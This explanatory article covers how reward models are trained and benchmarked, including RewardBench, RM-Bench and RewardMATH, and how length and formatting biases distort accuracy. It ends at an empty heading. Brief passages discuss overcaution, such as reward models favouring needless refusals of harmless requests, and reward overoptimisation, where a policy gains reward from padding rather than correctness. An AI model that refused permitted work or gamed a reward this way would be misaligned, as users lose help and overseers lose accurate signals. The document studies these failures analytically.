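# Reward-model accuracy and the effect of formatting bias on preference benchmarks

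## How reward models are trained and scored

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which estimates how good the answer is. Developers of language models use the reward where they would otherwise need a person to say which answer is better. Researchers test reward models on benchmarks, which are collections of prompts whose better and worse answers are already known. They usually report accuracy, the share of prompts on which the reward model gives the better answer the highest score.

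Accuracy on these benchmarks has a known weakness because many reward models give higher scores to long answers, bold text and bulleted lists. If the better answers in a benchmark happen to be longer or more neatly laid out, a reward model can pick them out by style (length and formatting). How reward models learn and what accuracy measures determine how much of the accuracy comes from style, and whether accuracy rises or falls when developers reduce a style preference.

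### What the scores are for

Reward models are best known for their use in training language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way. Labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train GPT-3 further with reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

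People cannot rank every answer that a model produces over a long training run, so a reward model learns from the rankings people did make and scores the new answers. The language model being trained is called the policy. With an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a small update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training usually also penalizes the policy for drifting too far from the starting model.

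A reward model can also improve answers without any training of the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

Developers also use reward models to filter training data. They generate many answers, keep the high-scoring ones and train on those. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a toy example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt yields one answer per prompt. Keeping the five highest scores overall yields two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. The second method compares scores between prompts, but standard reward-model training does not make those comparisons meaningful.

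### Learning from pairs

The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The label may come from a person or from another language model. "Chosen" only means better than the other answer. As Lambert points out, both answers can be wrong, and the reward model can still learn something from the pair.

To build the reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs one number after the last word of the answer. Then they fit the numbers to the pairs with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

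P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the loss

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all the pairs. When the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 88 percent and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores in the other direction.

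The loss depends only on the difference r(chosen) − r(rejected). Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it, so a reward of 4.48 is meaningful only when compared with the reward for another answer to the same prompt. The added constant can differ for each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that two reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt imply the same preferences, and also the same best policy when training includes the usual penalty for drift from the reference model.

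Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores matters a good deal when answers are filtered across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored a pool of answers with six reward models, kept the top 30 percent for each model, and looked up the helpfulness ratings that human annotators had given those answers on a scale from 0 to 4. They then subtracted from each score the average reward of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This did not change the rankings within any prompt, so accuracy and best-of-N choices stayed the same. But 23 to 50 percent of the selected answers changed, and the average helpfulness of the selection fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

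The loss also doesn't account for why a labeller chose an answer, so a reward model can learn to favour style. Suppose labellers who compare equally good answers pick the longer one 60 percent of the time. On those pairs, the loss is lowest when the longer answer scores about 0.41 higher, because that gap corresponds to a probability of 60 percent. The reward model therefore learns a preference for length by fitting its data correctly. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the common biases in preference data, and considers them easier to detect and mitigate than subtler ones such as sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user.

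Benchmarks for reward models often include two other kinds of scorer. One is a policy trained with DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, which learns from preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model. Such a policy still implies a reward for answer y to prompt x:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Here π is the probability that the trained policy gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability under the reference model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the larger ratio π/π₀ gets the higher reward.

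The other is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to compare or rate answers. Style has long been a concern with these judges too, and the judging prompt for MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, includes an instruction to disregard length.

### What accuracy counts

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, with categories for chat, safety and reasoning. For each item, the reward model scores the chosen and rejected answers separately, and the item is a win if the chosen answer scores higher. Accuracy is the share of items that are wins.

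Random scores give an accuracy of 50 percent when there are two answers to choose from. Most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers chance accuracy to 25 percent. An accuracy of 70 percent is therefore 20 points above chance on pairs but 45 points above on sets of four, so raw percentages from the two formats are not directly comparable.

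The highest accuracy a model can reach also varies between test sets. Lambert and colleagues put it between 60 and 70 percent on older test sets made from human preferences, because the annotators disagreed about which answer was better. For RewardBench, they looked for pairs with a checkable reason behind the label, such as a bug in the code or a factual error, so that a good reward model could in principle get every pair right.

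Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 10. This hardly matters for best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores decides which answer is chosen. It matters a lot for reinforcement learning, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025). If the reward variance, meaning the spread of rewards over the answers the policy is likely to give, is tiny, the policy gets almost no signal about how to change. The paper proves a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement, which grows in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore makes the bound ten times larger. As a result, a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one whose scores are further apart.

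These benchmarks almost always check only the order of a reward model's scores, but one subset of RewardBench 2 also measures the gaps between them. Its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. Part of the result depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers.

### A worked example: Schrödinger's cat

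*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers in three styles, includes an example small enough to check by hand. The prompt is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks.

The first answer, which is correct, describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, the state of being in two conditions at once. The second answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false because entanglement is a link between two particles. The third answer repeats the false sentence and adds seven words about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the three answers 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66.

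| Comparison | Rewards | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer against short wrong answer | 4.48 and 4.47 | +0.01 | Counts as correct |
| Correct answer against long wrong answer | 4.48 and 4.66 | −0.18 | Counts as incorrect |
| Long wrong answer against short wrong answer | 4.66 and 4.47 | +0.19 | No test of correctness, since both are wrong |

The reward model's accuracy on the two informative pairs is 50 percent, the same as guessing. If the format required the correct answer to outscore both wrong ones, the model would fail the item.

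In the first comparison, a matched pair, both answers have the same style. The reward model scores the correct answer only 0.01 higher, which amounts to a probability of 50.25 percent if the rewards are read as Bradley–Terry scores, but accuracy still counts it as a full win. In the second comparison, an opposed pair, the wrong answer has the favoured style. Its seven additional words raise its reward by 0.19, which outweighs the 0.01 for getting the physics right, so the reward model prefers the wrong answer.

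If the same seven words were at the end of the *correct* answer instead, and added the same 0.19, the correct answer would score 4.67 against 4.47 for the short wrong one. This would be an aligned pair, meaning that the chosen answer has the favoured style, and almost the whole margin would come from length. This reward model would have very high accuracy on a benchmark made up of such pairs.

One example cannot show how common the problem is. It also doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of length, because the added words have some content, even if it is vague and irrelevant. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher score to length, which seems the most natural reading for this prompt.

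### Three meanings of "bias"

A reward model has length bias if it scores a longer answer higher when the content is no better. It has format bias if it does the same for answers with bold text, lists, emojis, links or similar features. Researchers can measure both biases, but the measurement doesn't show whether the preference is a mistake. The word "bias" covers at least three different situations.

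Readers sometimes want formatting. A recipe with numbered steps is easier to cook from than the same recipe in one block of text, so a reward model that scores it higher is working correctly. Lambert devotes an appendix to arguing that style is part of what makes an answer valuable, and cites votes on Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models, as evidence that average users often like longer, more complete answers. But Lambert also points out that long answers can *feel* more thorough or trustworthy to someone who is judging quickly. A vote for a longer answer may reflect what the reader needed or only that the reader was in a hurry, and the two cases look the same in the preference data.

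In other cases, style merely accompanies quality. Liu and colleagues note that the builders of earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, because that was cheap. If the strong model also writes in a recognisable style, with more detail and tidier formatting, a reward model can rank these pairs correctly by recognising the style. This method fails when the worse answer has that style, but pairs in which the better answer has it don't reveal the problem.

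The cat example fits neither of these cases, and it is the only one of the three that is plainly an error. The reward for style outweighs the content, so a false answer ranks above a true one. A preference for detail doesn't justify this ranking, because the added detail doesn't correct the false statement. The association between length and quality doesn't justify it either, because it fails on this pair. The ranking contradicts a label that anyone can check in a physics textbook, and a policy trained on such rewards would gain more reward from adding words than from correcting the physics.

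The three are hard to tell apart in practice because a single style preference in the reward model can produce all of them. An extra 0.19 points for length would suit a reader who wanted more detail, help pick out the strong model's answer in a carelessly built benchmark, and rank the false account of the cat first. The effect of a style preference on accuracy therefore depends on its size, how often the favoured style appears in a benchmark's chosen answers and in its rejected ones, and how large the gaps in content are that the style has to overcome.

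## What the chat, safety and reasoning categories test

RewardBench has 2,985 preference pairs in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Lambert and colleagues took most of the prompts and answers from existing test sets for language models and checked the pairs by hand. Who or what wrote the two answers varies by category, which affects which surface cues a reward model could use instead of the skill being tested.

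| Part of RewardBench | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Skill | Surface cue that could also work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated | Recognising a thorough, correct answer | The style of strong models |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the prompt | Mostly answers a slightly different prompt | Reading the instruction closely | Polish, which can favour the rejected answer |
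| Safety | 740 | Refuses harmful requests, helps with harmless ones | Does the opposite | Telling the two kinds of request apart | The wording of refusals |
| Reasoning: code | 984 | Working code | Nearly identical code with a bug | Finding the bug | The kind of edit that made the bug |
| Reasoning: math | 447 | Human reference solution | Wrong solution by a language model | Checking the mathematics | Human or machine writing |

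### From pairs to a total score

Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair is supposed to have the same weight, so a large subset affects the result more than a small one. In Reasoning, Lambert and colleagues gave the 447 math pairs extra weight so that they count as much as the 984 code pairs. They also added a fifth category, Prior Sets, which averages accuracy on four older preference test sets. It has half the weight of the others because of its noise and its loosely defined tasks. The total is therefore

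(Chat + Chat Hard + Safety + Reasoning + 0.5 × Prior Sets) / 4.5.

ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the top model in the 2024 paper, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2, 97.3 and 74.3 on the five categories, which gives 89.0.

Under this formula, one Chat pair counts about 5.5 times as much as one code pair. If a reward model gets 50 more Chat pairs right by recognising a style, its total rises by 3.1 points. It would have to get about 275 more code pairs right to gain the same amount.

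### Chat and Chat Hard

Most of the Chat category comes from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts used to rank language models by how often their answers beat a reference answer. In the easiest subset, GPT-4 Turbo (97.7 percent win rate) wrote the chosen answers and Alpaca 7B (26.5 percent) wrote the rejected ones. Another subset compares answers from Tülu 2 70B with answers from the older Davinci003. The remaining 68 pairs come from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had rated the chosen answer 9 or 10 out of 10 and the rejected one 5 or lower.

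These pairs set a strong model's answer against a weak model's, which Liu and colleagues warned about. Lambert and colleagues tried to rule out length as a cue by designing the benchmark so that chosen answers would be about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. They built one subset of 95 pairs for this purpose. Its chosen answers, from Llama 2 Chat 70B, average 1,790 characters, and its rejected answers, from Guanaco 13B, average 1,774. Scores were lower on this subset than on the other easy chat subsets, but more than ten models still scored above 90 percent.

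So a reward model doesn't need a length difference to do well on Chat. But equal average lengths allow large differences within individual pairs, and matching length doesn't control for bold text, lists or tone. The paper calls for more detailed statistical tests.

Chat Hard takes 419 of its 456 pairs from LLMBar, a dataset meant to test whether LLM judges notice when an answer fails to follow the instruction. A hundred of these are ordinary comparisons. The other 319 are adversarial, and there are four kinds:

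- *Neighbor* (134 pairs): the rejected answer responds to a closely related instruction from the same dataset.
- *GPTInst* (92 pairs): GPT-4 writes an instruction similar to the original, and the rejected answer responds to that one.
- *GPTOut* (47 pairs): GPT-4 responds to the right instruction but has been told to be unhelpful.
- *Manual* (46 pairs): people wrote the trick pairs themselves.

The rejected answer may be fluent, detailed and correct about something the user didn't ask. A reward model that relies on polish may therefore pick the wrong answer.

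In the 2024 results, most of the leading reward models scored between 97 and 99 percent on Chat. Dedicated reward models scored much lower on Chat Hard. ArmoRM scored 76.8 percent, well ahead of the others, and FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM scored only 65.1 percent despite scoring 99.4 percent on Chat. The table below pools the published subset scores to separate the adversarial LLMBar pairs from the rest of Chat Hard.

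| Model | Chat | Chat Hard, ordinary pairs (137) | Chat Hard, adversarial pairs (319) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9 | 91 | 71 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9 | 91 | 43 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 95.8 | 74 | 52 |
| Zephyr-7b-gemma | 95.8 | 77 | 38 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 57.3 | 70 | 70 |

ArmoRM and Starling are indistinguishable on Chat and on the ordinary pairs, but 28 points apart on the adversarial ones, where Starling's 43 percent is below chance. Zephyr-7b-gemma did far worse on the GPTInst subset, getting 16 of 92 pairs right (17.4 percent). Random guessing would get about 46, which is more than six standard deviations higher, so something in the rejected answers must have raised their scores. These pairs can't show whether it was length, formatting or fluency, because nobody varied those features separately.

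Qwen1.5-14B-Chat has the opposite profile, scoring barely above chance on Chat but level with ArmoRM on the trick pairs. This doesn't establish that its rewards track instruction-following rather than style, because they are the implied rewards of a DPO policy and depend on the reference model. Lambert and colleagues note that the Qwen releases don't clearly document which reference model the developers used. In a separate experiment, they found that accuracy fell to near chance when they deliberately used the wrong reference model.

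Scores on the smaller subsets also warrant some caution. Each pair in GPTOut is worth 2.1 percentage points, so scores of 46.8 and 53.2 percent differ by only three pairs.

### Safety and the two ways to fail it

A reward model can fail the Safety category by favouring harmful answers or needless refusals. For 200 of the pairs, GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals and an "uncensored" version of Mistral 7B wrote the dangerous or offensive answers. Another 136 come from Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a responsible model should decline to answer.

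The other 404 pairs use prompts from XSTest, a dataset for detecting exaggerated caution. In 154 of them, the request is harmful and the chosen answer refuses. In the other 250, the request looks harmful only because it contains a trigger word, such as "kill" in a question about a frozen computer process. For these, the chosen answer helps the user and the rejected one refuses. When no model refused one of these prompts, Lambert and colleagues inserted a stock one-line apology.

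The obvious surface cue is refusal language. A reward model that always scored refusals higher would get roughly 490 of the 740 pairs right, or 66 percent, without being able to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. One that always preferred compliance would get 34 percent. Refusals are also often short, so a length preference can raise accuracy on one part of Safety and lower it on another.

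Lambert and colleagues found three patterns among the models they tested. The table has one example of each.

| Model | Pattern | Dangerous | Offensive | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should respond | Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Balanced | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 79.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Refuses too much | 93.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 41.6 | 90.4 |
| UltraRM-13b | Complies too much | 18.0 | 21.0 | 66.2 | 94.8 | 37.5 |

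UltraRM-13b scores very well on the harmless requests and very badly on the dangerous ones, as a model would if it preferred helpful-sounding answers indiscriminately. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scores below chance on the harmless requests, but its published Safety average is 76.3. The subset scores are more informative than the average and probably more reliable. Weighting the published subset scores by the number of pairs gives Qwen about 71 percent, and for some other models the published average is off by as much as five points.

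Changes to training data can shift the Safety score considerably. According to Lambert and colleagues, Zephyr-7b-alpha and Zephyr-7b-beta differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. The filtering for beta removed refusals, and beta scores 61.0 on Safety against 74.3 for alpha. On Chat, beta scores slightly higher, at 95.3 against 91.6. A low Safety score may not matter to a developer who uses a separate classifier to block harmful output.

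### Code pairs and the confound in math

The code half of Reasoning comes from HumanEvalPack, which has 164 programming problems in each of six languages, with a working and a buggy solution to each problem. The two solutions often differ by only one or two tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so their length and layout are almost identical. These pairs of solutions are the closest thing in RewardBench to matched pairs.

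Even so, a reward model can score well or badly on them for the wrong reasons. An old OpenAssistant reward model based on DeBERTa got 0.6 percent right in one programming language and 100 percent in another. No plausible level of programming skill would produce both scores, so the model probably reacted to some regularity in how the bugs had changed the text, which favored the correct code in one language and the buggy code in the other.

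The math half has a much bigger problem because a reward model that can tell human from machine writing can get all 447 pairs right without checking the math. The questions come from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The chosen answers are the human-written reference solutions, and the rejected answers are wrong solutions by a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.

A bias toward a particular writing style can also lower a model's score. Three of the weakest models on Reasoning, including the DeBERTa model, scored between 4 and 11 percent on the math pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, so these models distinguished the two groups of answers very well but consistently scored the wrong one higher. Poor mathematics alone can't easily explain this, but a bias toward the language model's writing style could. Lambert and colleagues had warned that the formats in the reasoning category might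 contain spurious correlations of this kind.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) examined the problem in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* and built a replacement called RewardMATH. According to the project page, people often skip steps when writing out a solution, so the human and machine solutions differ in form as well as in correctness. The page also cites findings that about 20 percent of the annotations in PRM800K, the dataset behind the rejected answers, are incorrect.

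RewardMATH narrows the difference in form and compares one correct solution with nine incorrect ones from various models. The reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct solution above all nine, so chance accuracy is 10 percent. A second measure, mean reciprocal rank, gives partial credit. The model gets a full point if the correct solution ranks first, half a point if it ranks second, a third of a point if it ranks third, and so on.

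The ranking of models changed greatly. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, one of the best models on RewardBench's math pairs, scored lower on RewardMATH than Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which had been last on RewardBench. InternLM2-7B-reward came first. Most LLM judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero because they rated the correct and incorrect solutions the same, and a tie doesn't count as a win.

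Scores fell sharply as well. *AceMath* (2024), which describes training a family of math models and a reward model for them, reports accuracies above 95 percent on RewardBench's math pairs but about 30 percent or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH. Part of this drop comes from having to beat nine opponents instead of one. A model that wins 95 percent of single comparisons would beat nine independent opponents only 63 percent of the time, and a model with 30 percent on RewardMATH might still be winning up to 87 percent of its single comparisons. But the number of opponents can't explain why the best and worst models changed places, so that reversal is stronger evidence than the drop in scores that RewardBench's math pairs were measuring something other than mathematics.

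Kim and colleagues also tested which benchmark better predicted the results of optimising a policy against the reward model. RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the optimised policy's results, but scores on RewardBench's math subset hardly did. In best-of-N sampling, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b was soon overoptimised, meaning that the selected solutions kept gaining reward while their quality fell.

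RewardMATH changed both the form of the solutions and the number of comparisons. To separate the effects, the researchers tested combinations of chosen and rejected solutions from the two benchmarks and concluded that both changes matter, according to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. The same group's broader follow-up, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), recommends that chosen and rejected answers differ as little as possible apart from correctness, and that benchmarks use many comparisons with answers from many models. It cautions against tuning a benchmark purely to predict overoptimisation, because the benchmarks that predicted it best were worse at predicting some kinds of downstream performance.

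### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, follows several of these recommendations. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and outside the Ties domain each prompt has one correct answer and three incorrect ones. About 70 percent of the prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Malik and colleagues also compared the prompts with twenty widely used language-model evaluations and made sure that none overlapped. The total score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus.

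**Factuality** (475 prompts) tests whether a reward model detects false statements. Some incorrect answers contain natural mistakes, and others come from models instructed to insert subtle errors. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to agree on which answers were accurate, which eliminated about 30 percent of the candidate items. The natural mistakes were harder for reward models to detect than the inserted ones.

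**Precise Instruction Following** (160) adds a constraint to the prompt, such as answering without the letter u or ending every sentence with an emoji, and a program checks whether each answer meets it. All four answers to a prompt come from the same language model, so a reward model can't succeed by picking the answer from the stronger model. Formatting can be part of the task here, so a reward model trained to ignore emojis could fail an item that requires them.

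**Math** (183) takes both correct and incorrect solutions from language models, which removes the contrast between human and machine writing. One question gives a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind it is. The incorrect answers call it obtuse, some because they treat 80 as more than 90.

**Safety** (450) compares one answer that declines the request with three that comply. Malik and colleagues left out several kinds of request on which people disagree about what a model should do. But if the declining answer is always correct, a reward model that favours every refusal would score very well here, whereas the 250 XSTest pairs in the first RewardBench would expose its bias.

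**Focus** (495) builds on the LLMBar idea. A language model slightly rewrites the user's question, and answers to the rewritten versions serve as the incorrect answers. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the incorrect answers discuss the bomb's effect on international relations, its environmental impact and changes in American public opinion.

**Ties** (102) covers questions with several right answers and has a two-part score. Every right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one must exceed the spread among the right answers. Suppose a reward model scores colours of the rainbow, giving "red" 5.0, "green" 4.8, "violet" 4.6 and the best wrong answer, "brown", 3.0. It passes both parts because the gap is 1.6 and the spread is only 0.4. If it gave "red" 8.0 instead,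 every right answer would still beat "brown", but the spread would be 3.4 and the model would fail the second part. In reinforcement learning, such a model would reward the policy more for switching from "violet" to "red" than for switching from "brown" to "violet".

Malik and colleagues used answers from twenty models, partly because they had discovered another surface cue. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models, and reward models built on a given model family ranked that family's answers somewhat higher than other reward models did. The preference remained after they separated the reward models by training data. A benchmark with answers from only one or two families would therefore give some reward models an unfair advantage.

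The table shows results for some of the leading models in the 2025 paper. The last row shows a reward model that Malik and colleagues trained.

| Model | Precise IF | Math | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (LLM judge) | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 82.1 |
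| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 76.1 |

Precise instruction following was the hardest domain for every model here, and even the best model failed a third of the items. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model without a reward head, was far ahead in math. An 8-billion-parameter reward model had the highest average score, ahead of much larger systems.

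Focus is nearly solved, which is surprising given the poor LLMBar results a year earlier. Training data seems to explain much of this. Among reward models built from the same 8-billion-parameter model, the best one trained on the Tülu preference data scored 71.3 percent on Focus, and the best one trained on the Skywork data scored 93.7 percent. On Factuality the order was reversed, with 74.3 percent for Tülu and 62.9 percent for Skywork.

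These numbers are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the Gemini and Claude judges in the table. Wizwand's *Reward Modeling*, a third-party tracker of benchmark results, lists a higher average of 86.5 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, a variant of the model in the top row.

### Overfitting to the first benchmark

By 2025 developers were optimizing for the first RewardBench. They could look up its prompts, compare their models on a public leaderboard and choose training data accordingly. The leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. This drop does not prove overfitting, because most of it could come from the new format, in which a model must score the correct response above three others instead of one. A model that wins 90 percent of single comparisons would win all three 73 percent of the time if the comparisons were independent.

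The correlation between the two benchmarks is better evidence. Malik and colleagues compared public reward models with models they had trained themselves and had not tuned for either benchmark. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for the public models, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that developers had optimised for the first version. The correlation for 17 of the researchers' own models was 0.97, but this probably overstates the agreement, since three of the 17 were deliberately bad and a few extreme points can raise a correlation considerably.

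Three of their training runs used the same starting model, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and differed only in the preference data. One source was the Skywork mix, 80,000 pairs that, according to Malik and colleagues, Skywork had selected to produce high scores on existing benchmarks.

| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 78.8 | 60.0 |
| Skywork | 87.1 | 65.8 |
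| Both | 85.9 | 68.0 |

Skywork data alone gives the best result on the original RewardBench, and the mixture gives the best result on RewardBench 2. The two rows differ by only one or two points, from single runs, so they are weak evidence that the Skywork selection suited the original benchmark particularly well. The Skywork data also improved the RewardBench 2 score by almost six points over Tülu alone, so most of what the reward model gained from it was useful on both benchmarks.

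Contamination means training on the test items themselves, but a model can overfit without it. Lambert and colleagues raised contamination as a possibility because the AlpacaEval and MT-Bench material was already public, but they did not identify a model that had trained on it. They did document a milder overlap, in which UltraRM-13b and PairRM had trained on the training portions of datasets whose test portions appear in Prior Sets. This is ordinary practice in machine learning, but it gives those models an advantage over ones that had never seen such data. Prior Sets has half weight, which limits the effect on the total.

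Another way to look for overfitting is to change a benchmark's wording while keeping the right answer the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) transformed reward-model inputs in ways that preserved their meaning or at least the correct ranking. Even small changes caused large drops in accuracy, and Wu and colleagues report that some leading models fell well below chance. A model that scored answers on their quality should still rank them correctly after a paraphrase. Wu and colleagues suggest that overfitting may account for part of the recent progress on standard benchmarks. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that reward models are brittle on all text, including text no developer tuned them for. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores cut the drop in accuracy on Chat Hard by about half.

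### High rank and social bias

RewardBench's Safety category mostly tests refusals of dangerous or offensive requests. It hardly covers stereotypes, so a high rank may or may not accompany less social bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested this on 27 models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. They could calculate RewardBench scores for 24 of the models, and the scores ranged from 47.8 to 95.0.

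The preference pairs on safety, ethics and stereotypes come from existing datasets. The stereotype pairs use StereoSet, in which a short context has one continuation that fits a stereotype and another that contradicts it. A reward model with no preference would pick each about half the time.

RewardBench rank predicted accuracy on the safety and ethics pairs quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 means two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated). Higher-ranked models also avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.52. The correlation for gender stereotypes was negative (−0.37) but not statistically significant. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred the gender stereotype and none significantly preferred the alternative.

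An overall score can hide bias in individual categories. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which scores 92.8 on RewardBench, chose the continuation that contradicts the stereotype in about 49 percent of all pairs. This looks neutral because deviations in opposite directions cancel out. The rate was 36 percent for gender, 42 percent for professions, 57 percent for race and 60 percent for religion.

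Tests of the same bias also gave conflicting results. ArmoRM had almost no gender preference on Winogender, which changes only the pronoun in a sentence. But on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied most closely.

Reward models that avoid stereotypes can also favour irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B-reward avoided stereotypes more than the other four models, but it scored an irrelevant sentence higher than a stereotypical one that fitted the context in 56 percent of pairs. The other four scored the relevant sentence higher in 87 to 95 percent. The irrelevant sentences were slightly shorter on average, but the difference between the models remained when Ghazaryan and Dönmez repeated the comparison with sentences of equal length. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text made InternLM2's results similar to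 those of the others, so at least part of the difference came from how the test presented the task.

The correlations with rank may reflect the base model a developer started from more than the quality of the reward model. The associations for race and religion disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only with others from the same family. The strong correlation on the safety and ethics pairs fell to 0.48 when they excluded the DPO policies, leaving 13 dedicated reward models with a RewardBench score.

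## Length and formatting in human votes and leaderboards

Preference data may reflect a liking for long or heavily formatted answers before any reward model is trained on it. Researchers can look for this by collecting many comparisons and checking how the winning answers differ from the losing ones, without changing any of the answers. This method uses real questions and answers, but length and formatting are not assigned at random, so a longer answer may have won because it was better.

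### What preferred answers have in common

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted words and formatting features in four preference datasets.

| Dataset | Who chose | Pairs | Words in preferred answer | Words in unpreferred answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | People | 49,865 | 192 | 160 | +20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 169,927 | 325 | 239 | +36% |
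| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,135 | 198 | 175 | +13% |
| RLHFlow | Mixture | 700,000 | 167 | 140 | +19% |

Preferred answers were longer on average in all four. Zhang and colleagues report that people and GPT-4 both favoured bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, but only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links. Both features are rare. In AlpacaEval, emojis appeared in 2.0 percent of preferred answers and 1.4 percent of unpreferred ones, and links in 1.6 and 1.3 percent. The answers people preferred also had links slightly more often (1.20 against 1.08 percent), but with about 50,000 pairs that difference could be due to chance.

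Zhang and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4's preferences are typically stronger than people's. The length figures support this less well than they seem to, because GPT-4 and the human voters judged different answers to different questions. In AlpacaEval, every model competes against the same opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, which wins most of its comparisons. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) report in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that its answers average 363 words. The preferred answers would therefore be long on average even if the judge ignored length. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 is also the judge, the gap is smaller than in the human votes. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 first scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the average decided the label.

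### Always picking the longer answer

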